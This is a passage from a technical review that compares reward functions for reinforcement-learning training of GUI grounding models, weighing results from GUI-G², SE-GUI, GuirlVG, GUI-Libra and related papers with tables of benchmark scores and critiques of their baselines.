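Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, study the same problem in agents that carry out multi-step tasks. Their training data records one action for each screen, although other actions might also advance the task. They call the resulting reward partially verifiable because a match with the recorded action shows that the agent's action is valid, but a mismatch doesn't show that it is wrong.

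Such alternatives are common in phone tasks. *MobiBench* (2025), a benchmark that accepts several actions per step, lists 12,339 valid actions for 4,173 screenshots, or about three per screenshot.

Yang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the probability J that an agent completes a task:

J ≥ 1 − H · C · (1 − M − η)

Here H is the maximum number of steps, and M is the probability of choosing the recorded action. η is the probability of choosing another valid action, which earns no reward. C measures how much more often the agent reaches certain screens than they occur in the recorded data. With H = 10, C = 1 and M = 0.9, the bound is 0 if η = 0, but 0.8 if η = 0.08. So agents with the same measured score can have very different guarantees of success.

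The first remedy is a KL penalty, which limits how far C and η can change during training. Across saved versions of the models, the correlation between the score on recorded steps and success on live phone tasks was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.63 without it.

The second remedy reduces the negative advantages, because a miss may be a valid alternative. It multiplies them by

λ = min(λ₀ + κ · p, 1)

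where p is the share of hits in the group and λ₀ and κ are constants. With a positive κ, misses count less when hits are rare. But hits are also rare when a target is simply hard, and the formula can't separate the two cases.

The published constants differ between models, and for some of them the scaling has almost no effect. The table shows λ calculated from those constants for groups of eight.

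| Model | λ₀ | κ | 1 hit | 2 hits | 3 hits | 7 hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Libra-3B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GUI-Libra-4B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 |
| GUI-Libra-7B | 1.4 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| GUI-Libra-8B | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Version trained by Yuan and colleagues (3B) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

Yang and colleagues tested the scaling separately on the 4B model. The success rate rose from 39.1% to 42.6% on AndroidWorld, which is four more tasks out of 115, and from 22.2% to 24.4% on a web benchmark. These gains are small enough that chance could explain much of them.

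Yuan and colleagues set both constants to 0.5 because, they write, the GUI-Libra paper gives no values for them. An appendix to that paper does give values, and those for the 3B model reduce the negative advantages much less. The third version in their experiment is therefore not an exact copy of GUI-Libra. It scored within half a point of the ordinary box reward on all four tests, but this doesn't contradict the original GUI-Libra results, which are for tasks with several steps.

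### Duplicate links under a dense reward

Yuan and colleagues tested only rewards that check whether a click lands in a box. Dense rewards may work less well when the target has a duplicate on the screen, because they score a click on the unannotated copy by its distance from the annotated one.

Suppose a second link has the same size and function as the example button and is centred at (500, 420), where the low click lands. The low click is now correct, but if the annotation marks only the button, SE-GUI, LPO and the Gaussian point reward still score it below the edge click, which misses both targets and does nothing.

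Suppose four clicks in a group of eight land at the centre of the lower link and the other four land in the blank space midway between the links, at (500, 360). The table shows the advantage of the four correct clicks. The clicks in the blank space have the same advantage with the opposite sign.

| Reward | Lower link annotated | Upper link annotated | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-in-box | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |
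| *UI-AGILE* | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| SE-GUI | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| LPO | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Gaussian point | +1 | about −1 | about 0 |

When the upper link is the annotated one, the point-in-box reward gives every click 0, so the group has no effect on training. The three rewards that give credit for near misses train the model to click the blank gap rather than a working link. If each link is equally likely to be the annotated one, the two effects cancel, so on average these rewards don't teach the model to prefer the link to the gap. As with the two neighbouring buttons, SE-GUI's bonus for a hit doesn't prevent this under GRPO.

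After eight misses, *UI-AGILE* crops the screenshot, always keeping the annotated copy but possibly cutting off the one the model chose.

Better training can't remove this kind of uncertainty, because the model can't tell which of two identical links the annotator marked. A dense reward could avoid the problem by scoring each click against every equivalent element and keeping the highest score. This requires a list of equivalent elements, which the probe can produce for websites it can run but not for screenshots.

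## Which reward gives the more accurate model

The cleanest way to compare two rewards is to train the same model twice on the same data, changing only the reward. Apart from the GUI-G1 experiment on box size, five groups report roughly this comparison, and their results disagree. In *GUI-G²* and in Yuan and colleagues' work on SE-GUI, dense rewards raised accuracy by four to six percentage points. *GuirlVG* got its best result by rewarding hits. In *GUI-Spotlight* (Lei, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a bonus for central clicks slightly lowered accuracy. In the MAI-UI report, Zhou and colleagues found little difference between dense rewards and the point-in-box reward.

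| Experiment | Test set | Alternative reward | Accuracy, hits only (%) | Accuracy, alternative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuirlVG | ScreenSpot | Point within 80 pixels of the centre | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| GuirlVG | ScreenSpot | Box, continuous IoU | 83.4 | 81.6 |
| GuirlVG | ScreenSpot | Box, IoU above 0.5 | 83.4 | 79.9 |
| GUI-G² | ScreenSpot-v2 | IoU above 0.5 | 87.4 | 85.8 |
| GUI-G² | ScreenSpot-v2 | Hit + IoU above 0.5 | 87.4 | 86.5 |
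| GUI-G² | ScreenSpot-v2 | Gaussian, inside the target box only | 87.4 | 88.4 |
| GUI-G² | ScreenSpot-v2 | Gaussian everywhere | 87.4 | 93.3 |
| SE-GUI, unfiltered data | ScreenSpot-Pro | Hit + distance | 27.1 | 31.3 |
| SE-GUI, filtered data | ScreenSpot-Pro | Hit + distance | 35.8 | 40.0 |
| GUI-Spotlight | ScreenSpot-Pro | Hit + bonus for central clicks | – | slightly lower |
| MAI-UI | – | Dense rewards | – | similar |

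### Overlap trains less accurate clicks than hits

In both experiments, rewarding hits gave a more accurate model than rewarding box overlap. *GUI-G²* makes the more direct comparison, because its model answers with a box under every reward. Rewarding an IoU above 0.5 gave 85.8%, rewarding hits gave 87.4%, and rewarding both gave a score in between. Gaps of one or two points from single runs could be chance, but the GUI-G1 experiment supports the same conclusion, since accuracy there fell under an IoU reward and rose under a hit reward.

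*GuirlVG* found a larger gap of 3.5 points between hits and thresholded IoU, but the models rewarded for overlap answered with a box, while the model rewarded for hits answered with a point. *GuirlVG* didn't train a model that answered with a box and was rewarded for the box's centre, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the reward rather than the form of the answer. Among the models that answered with boxes, continuous IoU beat thresholded IoU by 1.7 points.

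*GuirlVG* concludes that the best reward is the one that matches the purpose of the task. Its experiment supports this against overlap, but gives little evidence about dense rewards for points because it doesn't include one. The 80-pixel rule, like the hit reward, gives only 1 or 0. On the example button, it accepts clicks up to 60 pixels above or below the button and rejects clicks on the last 20 pixels at either end. Its accuracy still came within 0.7 points of the hit reward's, or about nine instructions, after *GuirlVG* chose the radius that gave the best accuracy.

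All four runs were short, with 500 updates on about 2,000 examples, and other settings changed accuracy just as much as the reward did. *GuirlVG* reports 83.7% accuracy when the prompt stated the screenshot's resolution during both training and testing, 87.4% when it never did, and 88.0% when it did so only during testing. That range is wider than the gap between the best and worst of the four rewards.

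### SE-GUI's gain from rewarding distance

Yuan and colleagues compared SE-GUI's dense reward with a sparse one, presumably 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. The dense reward added 4.2 points with each of two versions of the training data. The model was apparently Qwen2.5-VL-7B, since the finished 3B version of SE-GUI scores lower than the best run in this experiment.

The gain on unfiltered data equals about 67 of the 1,581 instructions in ScreenSpot-Pro. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 54.3% for office programs and from 14.3% to 25.0% for operating systems, but fell by about two points for creative and scientific software. With the sparse reward, the model ended at 27.1%, barely above the 26.8% that the paper lists for the untrained model.

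The comparison on filtered data is weak evidence for the dense reward until someone explains why the sparse reward's scores almost all match another model's. For five of the six kinds of software, they are identical, to the decimal, to the scores that Lei and colleagues list for UGround-V1-72B, a different and much larger model. For the sixth, computer-aided design, the sparse reward's score is 14.8% and UGround-V1-72B's is 13.8%. So many matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The cause is unknown, but it could be a copying error.

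The two runs with the dense reward don't have this problem, and they show that the data mattered more than the reward. Filtering raised accuracy from 31.3% to 40.0%, a gain of 8.7 points. The filter removed unclear instructions, badly placed boxes and items that the untrained model always hit, so its effect combines better labels with fewer groups that carry no signal. (The paper's text puts the benefit of filtering at 4.45 points. That figure seems to be the gap between the sparse reward on filtered data and the dense reward on unfiltered data.)

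If these runs used the flatter curve in the released code instead of the paper's formula, the model improved mostly because the reward distinguished wild misses from closer ones.

### A bonus for central clicks

Lei and colleagues tested a dense reward that leaves all misses at zero. Their model doesn't answer at once. It first calls tools that cut out parts of the screenshot, such as a quarter of the image or a rectangle it specifies, and it clicks when it has narrowed down the area. For the final click, they compared the point-in-box reward with

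r = 1 + b · (1 − d)^γ for a hit, and r = 0 for a miss.

Here d is the same measure that *UI-AGILE* uses, 0 at the centre of the target and 1 on its border. The constant b sets the largest possible bonus, and γ, which is at least 1, sets how strongly the bonus concentrates around the centre. On the example button with γ = 1, a click at the centre earns the whole bonus, the corner click earns 5% of it, and the edge and far clicks earn nothing.

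Lei and colleagues started from UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model already trained to operate screens, and trained it on 2,561 recorded dialogues to use the tools. They then ran 400 steps of reinforcement learning with each reward. The model trained with the dense reward levelled off at a slightly lower accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro. They plot the accuracy curves but don't give the figures in the text, so the difference may be noise.

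The reward for the final click was also only part of the total, with a weight of 0.3 in Lei and colleagues' standard recipe. The rest came from the tool calls and their format, and changing the balance among those parts had a clearer effect. Accuracy rose substantially when they gave more weight to choosing a quarter of the image that contains the target, relative to the IoU between a freely chosen crop and the target. They think picking a quarter is easier for the model because it doesn't require exact coordinates.

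*GUI-G²* includes a similar test. A model trained with its Gaussian reward restricted to the inside of the target box scored 88.4%, one point above a model trained with the plain hit reward. Together, the two experiments give no clear sign that rewarding central hits more makes a model more accurate.

This makes the conflict between the papers smaller than it looks. The large gains in *GUI-G²* and SE-GUI came from rewards that also rank misses, which the reward in *GUI-Spotlight* doesn't do. The MAI-UI result could contradict them, but Zhou and colleagues give it one sentence, without naming the dense rewards they tried or reporting any scores. Their model also differed in important ways. It was a version of Qwen3-VL that had already had supervised training on grounding, and the finished family reaches 96.5% on ScreenSpot-v2 and 67.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro without zooming.

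### GUI-G²'s hit baseline is too low

The largest reported gain, 5.9 points, is measured against the hit-trained model in *GUI-G²*, which scored 87.4%. The same paper lists 88.8% for the untrained model, so training on about 100,000 examples with a reward that used the same test as the benchmark had apparently made the model worse.

Strangely, the model trained with random rewards between 0 and 1 ended at 87.9%, half a percentage point above the model trained on hits. The paper presents the random run as a failure, but by the same standard the hit run failed too.

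The 88.8% may come from a different prompt or evaluation script, so the apparent drop could be misleading. Yuan and colleagues report 86.5% for the same untrained model, which would mean a gain of 0.9 points instead of a loss. But even by their lower figures, the hit-trained model in *GUI-G²* did worse on web pages than the untrained model, although the training data included web screenshots. It scored 84.9% on web text and 79.8% on web icons, while the untrained model scored 85.4% on web pages.

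Published scores for untrained models vary far more than this in other cases. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B on ScreenSpot-v2, Yuan and colleagues list 46.9%, *GUI-G²* lists 80.9%, and *Right Click, Wrong Box* measured 75.0%. For the 7B model on ScreenSpot, *GuirlVG* measured 72.6%, while *GUI-G²* lists 84.7%, which is higher than the score of any of the four models in *GuirlVG*'s comparison of rewards. Part of the gain from reinforcement learning in these experiments may come from the model getting used to a particular prompt and answer format.

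Other groups got much higher accuracy from the hit reward. The final GuirlVG model also started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on 5,200 examples with a reward for hits and format, and reached 91.9% on ScreenSpot-v2. The Gaussian reward would lead that score by 1.4 points instead of 5.9. The 1.4 points aren't a clean estimate of the reward's effect either, because the two systems differ in data, prompt and answer format. But the GuirlVG result does show that rewarding hits can bring this model well above 87.4%.

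The prompt is one of several training details that might explain the weak baseline. *GUI-G²* has one prompt that asks for reasoning and another that asks only for the box, but it doesn't say which one the hit baseline used. The Gaussian model scored 4.6 points lower with the reasoning prompt. If the baseline also reasoned first, the prompt alone could explain most of the gap.

The KL penalty is another candidate. *GUI-G²* uses a β of 0.04. In *GuirlVG*, the hit-trained model did slightly worse with that β than with a much weaker penalty. A strong penalty could plausibly harm the hit reward more than the Gaussian reward, because under the hit reward only the penalty updates the model when all the clicks in a group hit or all miss.

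How common such groups are depends on the data. When Luo and colleagues prepared the data for GUI-R1, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave a mixture of right and wrong answers on only about 1% of 14 million unfiltered examples. *GUI-G²* doesn't describe a filter for difficulty. If its data resembled GUI-R1's unfiltered data, the model would have learned from the hit reward on only roughly 1,000 of the 100,000 examples, at least at the start. This is speculation, but it would explain why the training achieved so little, and it fits the result for the sparse reward on unfiltered data in SE-GUI.

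### Distance curves from ten test items

*GUI-G²* supports its accuracy figures with curves of the distance between prediction and target during training. Under the Gaussian reward, the average distance falls steadily from 290 to 150 pixels. Under the sparse rewards, it fluctuates between 200 and 400 pixels. The paper concludes that continuous rewards guide the model to the target from any distance.

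The curves cover ten items from ScreenSpot-v2, chosen because the model's first predictions were wrong. Every 200 steps, the paper averages the distance over eight sampled answers for each item. With so few items, the average depends heavily on one or two of them. If the model learns to recognise two targets it had been missing by 700 pixels each, the average falls by 140 pixels, which equals the entire improvement.

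Average distance is also a poor measure of progress under a hit reward. When a model switches from one wrong icon to another, its click can move hundreds of pixels without changing its accuracy. Large swings in the distance curve therefore show only that the model hasn't settled on an element, not that training on hits is failing.

The Gaussian reward probably didn't guide clicks from that far away either, since both of its parts are almost zero 290 pixels below a target like the example button. More likely, the model learned from other screens to pick the right element, which reduced the distance.

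The paper's error analysis gives some support for this. On ScreenSpot-v2, the final model made 63 mistakes on icons and 19 on text. *GUI-G²* attributes the remaining failures mainly to a poor understanding of what elements mean, and less to imprecise positioning. It doesn't give the same breakdown for the hit-trained model, so readers can't check whether the Gaussian reward reduced near misses, as the theory predicts, or clicks on the wrong element.

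### The lead over SE-GUI

*GUI-G²* also compares its model with SE-GUI to argue that Gaussian rewards are better than distance rewards.

| Test set | SE-GUI-7B (%) | GUI-G²-7B (%) | Lead of GUI-G² (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot | 88.2 | 92.0 | 3.8 |
| ScreenSpot-v2 | 90.3 | 93.3 | 3.0 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 47.3 | 47.5 | 0.2 |

The paper attributes the leads on the first two test sets to the shape of the rewards. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the lead is about three instructions. That test has the smallest targets on the largest screens, so a reward scaled to the element should have its greatest advantage there over one scaled to the screen. Yet GUI-G² scores 19.6% on the test's icons, below SE-GUI's 21.0%.

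The training also differed in much more than the reward. GUI-G² was trained on about 100,000 examples and SE-GUI on 3,018. GUI-G² allowed images of up to 12.8 million pixels, while Yuan and colleagues limited their 7B model to 2 million because of their hardware. When they raised the limit for their 3B model from 1 million to 5 million pixels, its accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose steadily.

SE-GUI scored 40.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro after one round of training with the dense reward on filtered data. Two more rounds with the same reward, which used the previous model's attention maps to choose which examples counted, raised the score to 46.6%. That gain was larger than the gain from switching from a sparse to a dense reward, so the final scores don't show whether a Gaussian curve or a distance curve is better.

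The abstract of *GUI-G²* reports a 24.7% improvement over UI-TARS-72B, a larger model that learned from supervised examples, so the figure doesn't compare rewards. The *GUI-G²* model scored 47.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro and UI-TARS-72B scored 38.1%. The difference is 9.4 points, which is 24.7% of 38.1%. Yuan and colleagues calculate their 24.2% gain over the same model in the same way.

### Same reward, very different scores

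The next table compares these systems with others of the same size. Li and colleagues collected most of the ScreenSpot-Pro scores to compare with their own GUI-C². They describe all of these models as built on Qwen2-VL-7B or Qwen2.5-VL-7B, though GTA1 started from a version already trained extensively on screens.

| System | What earns reward, apart from format | Training items for RL | ScreenSpot-v2 (%) | ScreenSpot-Pro (%) |
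|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | – | – | 86.5 or 88.8 | 26.8 |
| GUI-R1-7B | hit, action type, text | 3,000 | – | 32.4 |
| GuirlVG | hit | 5,200 | 91.9 | 36.1 |
| SE-GUI-7B | hit + distance | 3,018 | 90.3 | 47.3 |
| GUI-G²-7B | Gaussian point + coverage | about 100,000 | 93.3 | 47.5 |
| GTA1-7B | hit | 70,000 | 92.4 | 50.1 |
| GUI-C²-7B | hit + distance + IoU | 4,824 | – | 50.8 |

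On ScreenSpot-Pro, the three systems that reward hits score from 32.4% to 50.1%, a spread several times the largest effect that any experiment attributes to a dense reward. The systems with the lowest and highest scores both give some credit for hits. The top two, GUI-C² and GTA1, differ by 0.7 points, although only GUI-C² zooms in. Comparing final systems can therefore support almost any claim about rewards, depending on which two are chosen.

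Results are similar for smaller models. InfiGUI-R1, SE-GUI, GUI-G1 and GUI-C² all have 3B versions based on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and each uses a different reward. With zooming switched off in GUI-C², they score 35.7%, 35.9%, 37.1% and 37.0% respectively on ScreenSpot-Pro. Differences in data and training could be hiding a real effect of the reward, but there is no sign of a large one.

Li and colleagues combine three kinds of reward, but the experiments in the main text of their paper don't remove them one at a time. Those experiments vary other parts of the method. The 3B model's accuracy was 46.4% with the full method, 43.7% without extra weight for difficult examples, and 37.0% without zooming.

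These scores are dated. In mid-2025, 47.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro was a strong result for a 7B model. By 2026, the 4B model GroundAnything had reached 76.0% and GPT-6 Astra about 93%. The older scores are still useful for comparing rewards within one experiment, but they don't show how much a current model would gain from a different reward.

### What could explain the disagreement

Answer format didn't determine whether a dense reward helped. The reward helped in SE-GUI, where the model answers with a point, and in *GUI-G²*, where it answers with a box. It had little or no benefit for the models trained by Lei and colleagues and by the MAI-UI team, which also answer with points.

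Target size is a more natural explanation, since small targets produce more groups in which every click misses. If size were the main reason, icons should benefit more than text, but the scores in *GUI-G²* only partly show this.

| Targets in ScreenSpot-v2 | Hit reward (%) | Gaussian reward (%) | Share of errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile text | 97.9 | 98.3 | 19 |
| Mobile icons | 87.2 | 91.9 | 37 |
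| Desktop text | 88.7 | 95.4 | 59 |
| Desktop icons | 72.1 | 89.3 | 62 |
| Web text | 84.9 | 94.0 | 60 |
| Web icons | 79.8 | 87.7 | 39 |

Accuracy rose by the most percentage points on desktop icons. But the share of errors eliminated was almost as large for desktop text as for desktop icons, and larger for web text than for web icons. The platform therefore seems to matter at least as much as the kind of target. That would fit with the hit baseline being generally weak on desktop and web screens, whatever the size of the elements.

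If a dense reward helped only in groups where a hit reward gives no signal, it should help less once data filtering has removed many of those groups. In SE-GUI it helped equally with and without the filter. But the sparse reward's scores on filtered data are doubtful, which weakens this evidence. Yuan and colleagues also kept the items that the untrained model always missed, where a hit reward is least useful.

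Removing these items as well would make the test of the hit reward fairer. Li and colleagues filter their data this way, but they don't compare rewards on it. Such a filter isn't always necessary, though. GTA1 trained its 7B model with the hit reward after a check for misplaced boxes, and the model still gained 2.7 points on ScreenSpot-v2.

The remaining difference between the studies is the model's accuracy before reinforcement learning, which fits the results fairly well. *GUI-G²* and SE-GUI started from a general model and report gains. Lei and colleagues and the MAI-UI team started from models with supervised training on screens and report none. A weaker starting model produces more groups in which every click misses, so there are more groups where ranking the misses can help.

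No experiment has tested this explanation directly by comparing the same two rewards on a weak model and a strong one. If it is right, dense rewards should matter less for newer models on ordinary screens, where Qwen3-VL-8B already scores 92 to 94% on ScreenSpot-v2 before any such training. They could still matter on professional software, where the same model misses about half the targets in ScreenSpot-Pro.
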